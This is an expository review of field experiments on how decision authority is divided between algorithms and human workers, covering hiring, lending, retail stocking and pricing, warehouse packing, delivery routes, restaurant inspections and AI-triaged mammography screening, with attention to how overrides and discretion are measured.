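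Most of the firm's recruiters did not expect the AI to improve results, and many expected it to make them worse. But 9.73 percent of applicants assigned to the AI got an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the AI were also more likely to start the job (6.62 against 5.63 percent) and to still be there a month later (5.42 against 4.62 percent). In a newer version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline.

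The AI made no hiring recommendations, so recruiters had none to override. Under random assignment, its net effect was still about one extra offer for every 100 applicants.

The use of AI interviewers also changed who could end an application during the interview. In the transcripts, human recruiters cut short about 25 percent of their interviews because the applicant failed to meet some requirement, while the AI cut short about 7 percent for that reason. Another 5 percent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it, and 7 percent because the system failed. Recruiters gave up some of their power to reject people at this stage, and a system failure could now interrupt an application before anyone had judged it.

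Recruiters also weighed applicants' scores differently when the AI had done the interview. Among applicants who came in person, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a recruiter's interview and by about 7 after an AI interview. The score on the standardized language test, which neither the AI nor the recruiter controlled, counted for somewhat more after an AI interview. Recruiters gave the interview scores in both cases, but they seem to have trusted those scores less when they had not done the interview themselves.

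Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had done and gave those applicants better scores on average. They may have been more lenient, but leniency alone would not explain why 73 percent of the AI-interviewed applicants who accepted an offer started work, compared with 69 percent of those interviewed by humans. Better information is a plausible reason, since the AI's interviews covered more topics. The arrangement did not save time. Reviews piled up, so among successful online applicants the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after a human one.

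*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that these results come from one provider, one labor market and one kind of job. Jabarian also became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the experiment. Other employers have gone further by having applicants record their answers alone and letting AI assess them. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) study this combination in another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*. Here the AI gives recruiters an assessment as well as the material for making one, and a recruiter who accepts its scores may have little left to decide.

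### A law that depends on how much the tool decides

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must publish a bias audit comparing the tool's results by race and sex, and must tell candidates about the tool. But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. The city's rules define this narrowly, so a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way, such as through a person's judgment.

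The law would seem to cover an employer that automatically rejects 480 of 500 applicants based on a score. But if a recruiter can look through the 480, the employer can argue that the score is one of several factors and weighs no more than the others. Whether it does depends on how the recruiter actually works, which outsiders can't see. The employer is therefore the first to decide whether the law applies, and if it decides the law doesn't, it publishes nothing that would let anyone check.

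This made it hard to tell whether employers were obeying the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool left people enough discretion to fall outside the law. "Null compliance" is the study's term for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law.

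The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had the same difficulty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a guide from an IT services company. The guide also lists two complaints. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so the low number of complaints is not reassuring.

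*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, and in January 2026 DLA Piper warned employers that enforcement could become stricter. Better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits would catch employers that admit to using a covered tool and then do the audit badly, but would do less about employers that have decided they are exempt. A test based on screening authority would be easier to check, because recruitment software can record whether anyone opened an application before it was rejected, though a recruiter can open a file without considering it.

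## Comparing ways of dividing authority: lending

Software and people often decide at different stages of hiring, but either can make an entire lending decision. A lender can let people decide alone, let a machine decide alone, or have a person decide after seeing a machine's recommendation. Khoei points out that lenders vary widely in how much they automate, and some still rely mainly on people. A lender could find out which arrangement suits it by randomly assigning applications among the three, but the main field studies each cover only part of that comparison.

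### Underwriters against an equation

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared people deciding alone with software deciding alone at one of the largest car lenders in the United States. Car dealers send a customer's loan application to several lenders, which bid for it. An underwriter at each lender decides whether to bid and what interest rate to ask. In 2013, this lender introduced software that could do the underwriter's whole job, and the lender began randomly assigning each application to either the software or a person. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

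The software was simple by current standards. Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that it used a regression equation to estimate the risk of default from facts about the borrower. Human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers and set an interest rate for each tier.

The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 percent on the money invested. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points (10.2 percent) more. Its borrowers also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points (6.8 percent), even though it charged them 0.44 points more interest. Asking for more interest can raise a lender's profit per loan, but the lender may then lose many auctions. The machine does not seem to have done so, since it made roughly the same number of loans as people did, according to a preliminary version of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020). Management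 grew more confident in the machine and later gave it a larger share of the work.

Human underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky borrowers and on loans whose outcome was hard to predict. The way the lender paid them may partly explain this. Underwriters earned an average of 41 dollars per contract plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed, according to Indarte (2021), who discussed the study at a conference. They therefore gained from winning auctions, even at a rate too low for the risk.

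The clearest sign of this comes from one of the lender's rules. To lend a high-risk borrower more than 125 percent of the car's value, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. Human-underwritten loans bunched just below 125 percent, where underwriters could still bid competitively. Jansen and colleagues report that in that group, the machine's loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years, and its profit advantage grew from 2.7 to 7.5 points.

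Jansen and colleagues also think that people struggle to weigh many facts at once, which would explain their poor results on complex loans. Indarte questions this, because complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. The answer affects who should decide, because if the bonus was the problem, the lender could have fixed some of it by changing the bonus and leaving the decision with people. Indarte also asks whether the machine would do as well with small-business loans, where more depends on facts that aren't in the application form.

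### A slider for trade creditors

A supplier that delivers goods before being paid is lending to its customer. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 such lenders, called trade creditors, that used the credit-scoring platform Credit2B. The platform's neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late and recommends a credit line, the most the supplier should let the customer owe.

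The researchers randomly gave half of the lenders a slider. It started at the recommended credit line, and lenders were invited to move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the machine's score and credit line. The experiment tested what happens when departing from the recommendation becomes easier. It did not test the machine alone, because lenders in both groups made the final decision.

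The increase in deviation from the recommended credit lines was 18 percent larger in the group with the slider than in the other group. This small change to the screen shifted some real authority to the lenders, although their formal authority stayed the same. They made large increases for some customers and smaller cuts for others, but did not lend more in total.

On average, giving lenders the slider reduced credit risk. They moved credit toward customers who later paid more punctually and had better scores. But the improvement came only from private companies with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private companies that used social media. The machine's public data on those businesses apparently left lenders with little useful private information to add. A lender's advantage may therefore shrink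 as models draw on more data, even if the lender knows just as much.

Discretion increased credit risk among customers whom several suppliers were competing for, but lenders with the slider also saw a larger increase in later orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that the lenders knowingly accepted more risk to win sales, whereas the model was built only to predict late payment. A researcher who judged these lenders by credit risk alone would count some of their commercial decisions as errors, just as ranking defendants by risk alone counts leniency toward the young as an error. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales made up for the risk. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

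### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that lends to small business owners in China and has used all three arrangements. From 2016 to 2020, its loan officers made the decisions. In 2021, the company handed every decision to an AI system. In mid-2023, it hired experienced loan officers from other lenders and gave them the final say, with the AI's recommendation as a starting point.

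Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal, neither of which is a decline in the AI's accuracy. The first is a new cap on interest rates, set at 24 percent for this company. Without a cap, a lender can accept a risky borrower by charging more. In a simplified case where a default wipes out the whole loan and the lender has no other costs, the break-even interest rate is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of default. A 15 percent chance of default requires 17.6 percent interest, which the cap allows, but a 25 percent chance requires 33.3 percent, so the lender has to refuse. A cap therefore makes it more valuable to find out which risky-looking applicants are safer than they look.

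The other reason was competition from lenders pursuing the same clients. The company wanted to grow by reaching a wider range of small businesses, and it expected that judging these new clients would depend more on information that is hard to put into a database.

The company now uses a different arrangement from its original one. The AI still examines more than 20,000 variables for each application and recommends approval or denial. It also suggests a loan amount, interest rate and term, even when it recommends denial. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

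### What the 61 percent is a share of

The study covers only loans that officers approved in 2024, and the AI had recommended denying 61 percent of them. Privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about applications it rejects, so the data leave out every case in which an officer accepted the AI's advice to deny. The 61 percent therefore cannot show how often officers overrode that advice.

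The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject an applicant whom the AI would approve. If that is true, officers and the AI agreed on almost all of the rejected applications, which are missing from the data, and the override rate over all applications must be below 61 percent. How far below depends on how many applications the company rejected, which nobody outside the company knows. The table shows three hypothetical cases, each with 1,000 approved loans, 610 of them approved against the AI's advice.

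| Applications that the AI and the officer both rejected | Share of AI denials that officers overrode | Share of all recommendations that officers overrode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61% |
| 1,500 | 29% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 13% | 12% |

These shares count only yes-or-no decisions. Officers also changed the terms. On average, they approved a credit line of 162,000 yuan where the AI recommended 127,000, charged 14.5 percent interest instead of 18.2, and gave borrowers 25 months to repay instead of 17. The override rate could be far higher if it included any change of terms.

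None of these rates measures the AI's influence. To measure it, the company would have to hide the recommendation in some cases, as the courts in Dane County and Utah did.

### What the officers added to profit

For each loan, Chen and colleagues compared the company's actual profit with an estimate of what it would have made on the AI's terms. In one of their examples, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The client borrowed 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that with half the credit line the client would have borrowed half as much, so the AI's terms would have brought in 3,491 yuan. By this measure the officer added 2,442 yuan, or 2.4 percent of the amount lent. For loans the AI had recommended denying, they assumed the company would instead have lent the money to someone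 else at the previous month's average rate.

On average, officers added profit equal to 0.2 percent of the amount lent, but their effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. They reduced profit on about 43 percent of the loans, and their worst decisions lost far more than their best ones gained. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. With about 770 loans per officer in the study, the difference comes to roughly 800,000 yuan per officer for the year, before subtracting the officer's pay.

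That gain came mainly from lending more. In the example, the officer's loan earned 5.9 yuan for every 100 lent, while the AI's smaller loan would have earned 7.0. If the company could have lent the extra 50,000 yuan elsewhere on similar terms, it would have earned more by following the AI. A small positive average is therefore weak evidence that officers choose better loans than the AI.

The calculation also applies the borrower's actual repayment record to both sides of the comparison, so it leaves out the benefit of an AI denial that would have avoided a bad borrower. This probably matters little at this company, which almost always recovers the principal. Its collectors may pressure borrowers by contacting their relatives and business associates, and it sues if that fails. The same overrides could be much more expensive at a lender that loses the principal when borrowers default. The loans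 that officers approved over the AI's denial earned less than the loans both approved, so the denials did carry some information.

### When officers helped and when they did harm

Officers had to explain their decisions, so Chen and colleagues could search the explanations for information that the AI lacked. One officer noted that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help repay the loan. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished. Officers added more profit on loans with comments like these. They added less when they came from the same province as the borrower, or when they had fallen behind in the number of loans approved that day, as the company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

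Until July 1, 2024, the company's evaluations of officers focused on the number of loans they approved. It then began giving equal weight to the default rate. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' contribution was when each factor was present, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Factor | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
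| Comment mentions business prospects | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Application from a remote region | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Officer behind in approvals | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.5 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| Approved at the busiest hours | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The finding about shared provinces is one of the more convincing because random assignment partly determined which officer got which borrower. It suggests favoritism, and the penalty shrank once officers had to answer for defaults. Remote regions showed the same pattern. Officers were supposed to visit and check on the employees who prepared applications there, but they probably did so less often.

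Chen and colleagues interpret the poor results for borrowers with other loans as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better. They argue that the AI is particularly good at such complicated cases and that officers should have deferred to it. One officer told them that more than a decade of experience made the officers better judges than the model. But officers might do badly on these loans simply because the loans are difficult.

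The new evaluation rule seems to have made officers use their private information better and favor their own province less, while their results got worse at busy times and on complicated loans. But the study has no comparison group that kept the old rule, and at about the same time the company separated the officers' department from the one that recruits borrowers, which could have had similar effects. Each factor in the table, even after adding the month, the industry and the individual officer, accounts for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in what officers added, so most of the difference between their good and bad overrides remains unexplained.

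### Showing officers the machine's reasons

A loan officer who can override an algorithm needs some way to recognize its mistakes. Tian Lu and colleagues tested one in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment with loan evaluators and an algorithm that was already highly accurate. They varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind each recommendation, although *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an ASU News interview with Lu, presents the study as encouraging officers to question AI.

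Lu says that evaluators were much more likely to disagree with the algorithm when its reasons seemed inconsistent with its recommendation, and that those disagreements were more likely to improve the decision. For example, an algorithm might recommend denying a loan but highlight the applicant's steady income and years of punctual repayment. An evaluator can tell that something is wrong from those factors, but not from the recommendation alone.

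Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons made better choices about when to override it, though they did not override it much more often overall. They turned away fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who went on to default. Because the algorithm was usually right, overriding it too often led to worse decisions. A lender that tracked only its override rate would have seen little difference between evaluators who saw the reasons and those who did not, and might have concluded that showing them was pointless.

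### Mortgage lenders with stricter rules than the software

American mortgage lenders also decide after seeing a recommendation. Most use software from government-backed institutions that predicts the risk of default and checks whether the loan qualifies for a government program. The lender's own underwriter makes the final decision and does not have to follow the recommendation. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. In every racial and ethnic group, lenders denied more applicants than the software did.

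Some of those denials reflect facts that emerged later, such as income the lender could not verify or a house worth less than expected. Others come from "overlays", extra requirements that a lender adds to the software's. The government bears most of the credit risk, but a lender may still want overlays because it could have to take back a bad loan or face a lawsuit. Underwriters can also approve someone the software would not, such as an applicant with a good explanation for a blemish in their credit history.

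Overlays make overrides harder to interpret. When an underwriter denies an applicant whom the software would approve, the denial appears in the records as a person's departure from a recommendation, but the lender's own rules may have required it. In that case, whoever at the lender wrote the overlay had the real authority over that applicant, and it would be a mistake to count the denial as an exercise of the underwriter's judgment.

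Overrides could also conceal discrimination, since the software does not consider race but the people who override it might. Lenders denied Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than White applicants. The gap was 4.3 points among applicants with the same software recommendation, and 2 points after Bhutta and colleagues also adjusted for credit score, debt, income, the size of the loan relative to the home's value and other recorded facts.

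To test whether the last 2 points of the gap reflected unequal treatment, the researchers measured each large lender's strictness by how often it denied White applicants with similar records. The unexplained gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at stricter ones. One would expect this pattern if strict lenders demanded more of something missing from the data, such as savings, and Black applicants had less of it on average. Stricter lenders' loans also performed better than the recorded facts would predict, which suggests that their extra standards picked out safer borrowers.

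Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the 2 points overstate how much lenders treated similar applicants differently by race. That leaves open whether the overlays are justified. A lender can apply a stricter rule to everyone and still turn away more Black applicants than the software would, and such a rule is harder to justify when the government would have covered most of the loss.

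## Measuring what discretion is worth: stores, warehouses and field inspections

A mortgage lender may wait years to learn whether its underwriters were right to depart from the software's advice. A shop that overrules its stocking software can soon see what sold, and a warehouse can time its packers. Such businesses can measure the value of the right to override as the profit they make when people may change the system's recommendations, minus the profit they make when the recommendations take effect unchanged. This value can be negative, because overrides can reduce profit.

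### Merchants at auto-parts retailers

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. Merchants, the employees who manage its products, could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

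A retailer with results like these can allow overrides only on growing products. Suppose overrides add 600 dollars of profit on growing products and lose 1,600 dollars on older ones. Abolishing all overrides would gain the firm 1,000 dollars, while abolishing them only for older products would gain 1,600. Merchants' private information could explain the difference. A model that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, so a merchant who talks to mechanics and suppliers may have better information. She probably has less to add for a part with ten years of sales.

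A newer experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and profitability was 4.92 percent higher on average than with no human intervention. The results may differ because correcting the forecast let merchants contribute what they knew about demand while the algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold. But the two experiments may differ in other ways too, and neither directly compared the two kinds of intervention.

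The newer experiment also found that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily increase profits. A forecast that is one unit too high leaves a cheap part on the shelf for a while, while one that is a unit too low may lose the store a sale. A firm that judged its merchants only by forecast accuracy would treat these errors as equal.

*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, an FM magazine article by Choi, Forker and colleagues, describes their study of a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million different parts, while an average store has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each of several thousand stores should stock, and a handful of managers can overrule it. In the product category the researchers examined, managers overrode 48 percent of the recommendations.

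The researchers counted a decision as right if the manager left a justified recommendation alone or changed an unjustified one in the appropriate direction. They seem to have judged this by whether the part was likely to sell, since they fault managers for leaving out parts that probably would have sold. By this standard, 53 percent of decisions were right. In 38 percent, managers overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10 percent they accepted its recommendation when they might have improved on it. These last two shares were calculated by subtraction, and the total exceeds 100 because of rounding.

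| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager followed it | 43% | 10% |
| Manager overrode it | 38% | 10% |

About four in five overrides were therefore mistakes, and managers who never intervened would have been right about 81 percent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the article's encouraging view of human judgment. The count has two weaknesses, however. A part that a store never stocked has no sales there, so the researchers had to estimate how it would have sold, just as the bail researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. The count also treats every mistake equally, although failing to stock a popular part may cost far more than stocking a slow one.

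Choi and colleagues found that managers improved decisions on new products and on products with volatile demand, where past sales are a poor guide. But managers hardly concentrated their overrides on these products. The odds of an override were only 10 percent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise a rate of 48 percent to about 50. Some of the bad overrides happened because managers gave in to independent store owners who wanted to hold less stock. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), two accounting bodies' summary of the research, reports that analysts who specialized in choosing stock made worse decisions than generalists. It attributes people's improvements to varied information that they have and the model can't capture.

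### Clearance prices at Zara

At the end of each season, the fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks and cuts prices as the sale goes on. One manager per country sets the prices. In 2008, Zara tested software that recommended prices to maximize revenue, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8 percent. Managers' pay depended on the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the software once it was available everywhere.

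Many Zara managers did not follow the pricing software's recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analyzed seven clearance sales between 2010 and 2013. In the first, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores departed from 39 percent of the recommended prices. Managers in countries run by franchise companies, which were free to ignore the software altogether, departed from 53.6 percent. Both groups set a lower price than recommended more often than a higher one, typically by cutting a price the software had advised leaving alone.

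Before the software arrived, managers worked from a weekly report on stock and sales. They usually cut a price when items were selling too slowly to run out by the end of the sale, and many aimed to sell at least 90 percent of their stock. That rule can reduce revenue. Suppose a store has 100 coats left and could sell 60 of them at 40 euros or all 100 at 20 euros. The higher price would bring in 2,400 euros instead of 2,000, even though 40 coats would go unsold.

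The pattern of overrides suggests that managers were still using the old rule. The chance of an override rose by about one percentage point in both groups for each extra week that the stock would take to run out. Managers in Zara's own countries also overrode the software more often when they had more prices to set, while franchise managers relied on it slightly more. The managers in Zara's own countries tended to merge price levels, which left them with fewer decisions the following week.

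Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen but let them keep the right to set prices. In summer 2011, it began to show each manager the measure that the software maximized, which was clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. Adherence did not detectably change. Managers had no way to tell whether a given score was good. In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year next to the current one. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in countries where Zara runs its own stores.

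Zara made each change for everyone at once, so the only comparison group is the own-store managers, who had helped to develop the screen. Still, if franchise managers had merely needed a reminder that the software existed, the first change, in 2011, should have worked too. The effect was largest, at about 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least. Those who had followed it most became about 5 points less likely to follow it. Part of that difference may be chance, because people with unusually low or high scores in one period tend to move toward the average in the next.

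The cost of the overrides is less certain. Managers who departed more often from the recommendations earned less revenue, according to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from the business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca teaches. But a manager with unpopular stock might both cut prices more and earn less, whatever the software advised. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the recommendations were worth following, though it covered only two countries.

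### Store managers who reorder stock

Many shop managers receive daily or weekly suggestions of what to reorder. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, worked with a chain that introduced such a system in some stores and left others unchanged. The system used little more than a moving average of past sales, and managers could override its suggestions. Service levels, which measure how reliably customers find products in stock, improved by 2.9 percent without extra inventory, and managers spent 36.5 percent less time on ordering each day.

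Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended. In interviews, they said they expected a rise in demand that the system had not yet detected. They tended to postpone orders for slow sellers because they worried about excess stock. Li and colleagues argue that this discretion makes up for the simplicity of the algorithm. That is plausible, but the experiment compared stores with and without the system, so measuring the value of the overrides would require a third group of stores that had to accept every recommendation.

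Another field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, gives a less favorable account of managers' timing. They delayed orders the system recommended, rushed to place orders it did not, and inflated the quantities. They also relied on themselves when demand was steady and following the precise algorithm helped most, but tended to comply when demand was erratic and their own judgment was most valuable. The researchers call this the "compliance trap" and think managers hand over the decision when it feels difficult. The franchise managers at Zara behaved a little like this, following the software more when they had more prices to set.

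A retailer could respond by blocking only the overrides that are likely to be mistakes. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examined this option using orders for perishable products at an upmarket European chain. Managers ordered less than the system proposed in 20.7 percent of cases when the product had recently run out, compared with 14.6 percent when it had not. One would expect the opposite, since an empty shelf suggests the last order was too small.

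The proposed explanation is "censorship bias", or treating sales as if they were all of demand. Suppose a store stocks 20 tubs of yogurt and sells out by early afternoon. The system estimates from the morning's pace that customers would have bought 35 and proposes 35 for the next day. The manager sees that 20 were sold, thinks 35 is too many and orders 20, so the yogurt runs out again. In the data, these reductions raised the risk of another empty shelf more than reductions in which managers stuck too closely to their usual order size. In a simulation, blocking reductions after a product had run out prevented some repeat shortages and added little to inventory costs. Under this rule, managers would keep the rest of their discretion.

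Some overrides are better treated as information for improving the software. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that managers in five supermarkets regularly moved orders earlier. The researchers used this pattern to devise a way to improve the automated system. They also note that managers may depart from the system's advice because their incentives differ from its aim of minimizing costs. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested an algorithm's advice on which drinks to put in vending machines. Workers were reluctant to follow it, but became more willing once the algorithm included their own forecasts.

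### Packers and drivers

At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells warehouse workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages and that this made packing slower. The researchers call it an "information deviation" when the packer has a better solution, for instance because the items don't fit in the prescribed box. In a "complexity deviation", the instructions would work, but the packer finds them too difficult or not worth the trouble, for instance because the items almost fill the box and may take several attempts to pack.

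Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the prescribed box for those packages in advance rather than trying to make packers more obedient. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

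Alibaba's packers overrode the algorithm less often after it was changed to include some of their habits. An analyst who had only the override log might wrongly conclude that the packers had become more deferential. Adherence also rose at Zara, but there the managers brought their decisions closer to the software's recommendations.

Drivers depart from instructions far more often than packers do. In a 2018 MIT project, Li and Phillips studied delivery crews for a large soft-drink company in Mexico and the United States. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025), which summarizes the project, reports that about 75 percent of deliveries did not follow the planned order. Crews were more likely to depart from the plan, and to add distance by doing so, on routes with more customers.

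Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul estimated how much longer routes take when couriers choose the order of stops. Using records of 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai, they predicted the travel time between stops and computed the fastest order for each of about 54,000 routes. Couriers went to the computed next stop 47 percent of the time. The rate was 65 percent with two parcels left and below 30 percent with 14 or more. Couriers preferred nearby stops. If the computed stop was more than about 37 percent farther away than an alternative, in both distance and time, they were more likely to choose the alternative. The median route that couriers chose was predicted to take 54 percent longer than the computed route.

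The 54 percent does not measure the loss from overriding a recommendation, because the researchers did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, and the couriers may never have seen a recommendation like the computed one. Nobody drove the computed routes either, so the true loss could be considerably smaller. The couriers' own routes took a median of 51 percent longer than the model predicted, and the computed routes might well have run late too. A program that searches for the fastest predicted route is also likely to pick one whose time the model has underestimated.

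The researchers suggest raising adherence by showing couriers only the best two or three next stops. They have not tested this. Zara, by contrast, gave managers more information and let them choose any price. Couriers would still choose among the stops shown, but whoever designed the screen would already have ruled out most of the alternatives.

### Inspectors who kept the choice of where to go

City restaurant inspectors rarely have time to visit every restaurant as often as they should, so predicting which kitchens are breaking the rules could be valuable. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a pilot in one large American city, which an earlier draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues describes in detail. The pilot ran for eight weeks in early 2016. Before each two-week period, inspectors listed restaurants in the order they planned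 to visit them. One algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more sophisticated one also used data from the review site Yelp. The city mixed the top choices from all three rankings in random order and asked each inspector to work down the resulting list.

The city scored violations from 1 point for minor defects to 5 for problems likely to cause illness. Among the restaurants that inspectors visited, those that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, while those that only an algorithm had ranked highly averaged about 5 points more. The simple algorithm did about as well as the sophisticated one, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizable difference between the two.

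Inspectors visited 58 percent of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, but 27 to 29 percent of those that only one algorithm had ranked there. Moving ten visits from the first group to the second would have uncovered about 50 more points of violations if the unvisited restaurants were like the visited ones, which nobody knows. The lists did have some effect, since inspectors went to nearly 60 restaurants that they had not ranked highly. According to the published paper's summary for managers, better predictions did not "fully translate" into better decisions.

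The inspectors mainly defended their choices by saying that the lists ignored travel and that they had gone to nearby restaurants where they expected violations. But they often passed over a restaurant on an algorithm's list that was closer than the one they visited next. The researchers also checked whether inspectors had favored overdue inspections, more serious violations or more popular restaurants, and found no significant improvement on any of these. Inspectors did choose older businesses, open for an average of 7.3 years, compared with 1.7 to 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices. They may have been following rules of thumb about which kinds of restaurant are dirty.

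Other explanations fit less well. Inspectors did not know that an algorithm had supplied part of the list, so they can't have been rejecting it for that reason. They also changed neighborhoods every two years, which gave them little time to befriend owners. For the pilot, however, inspectors had just written down where they intended to go, and some may have followed those plans. They may also have based their rankings partly on convenience, in which case the comparison understates how well they could predict violations.

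Kim and colleagues conclude that how an organization designs and manages decision authority can determine how much it gains from prediction. In the draft, they suggest that this may matter at least as much as buying more sophisticated algorithms. Following Athey, Bryan and Gans, they hold that whether the algorithm should choose the restaurants depends on how much private information inspectors have, how biased they are, how well their incentives match the department's aims and how their predictions compare with the algorithm's. Clearer objectives or stronger incentives might improve inspectors' choices without reducing their discretion. None of the 55 inspection departments they interviewed had removed that discretion, and even those with algorithms left inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

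*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which analysts were randomly given lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. Managers had been using their discretion to match cases, presumably to the analysts best suited to them. Adding a suggested completion date to randomly chosen cases raised timely completion by about 4 points without changing the managers' authority.

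## Checking which cases reach a person

An escalation rule determines whether a person sees a case at all, or whether a second or more senior person does. Unlike the restaurant inspectors, who knew about any kitchen they skipped, people may never know about a case the rule doesn't send them. The rule can shift more authority than any single recommendation because one threshold applies to thousands of cases. Medication alerts work this way on a small scale, since an order that triggers no alert goes through without a second look. Like job applicants whom software screens out, cases that aren't escalated don't appear in an override log, so an organization has to examine the rule itself.

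### One radiologist or two

In Sweden's breast screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used an AI score to determine how many radiologists read each one. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also use the AI to help spot suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading.

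*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent and that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The workload figure shows roughly how many women lost their second reader. Double reading takes two readings per woman, so a 44 percent cut leaves an average of about 1.12. If every scan was read at least once, only about 12 percent can have been read twice. Because of the AI's score, the other 88 percent had no second radiologist who might have disagreed with the first.

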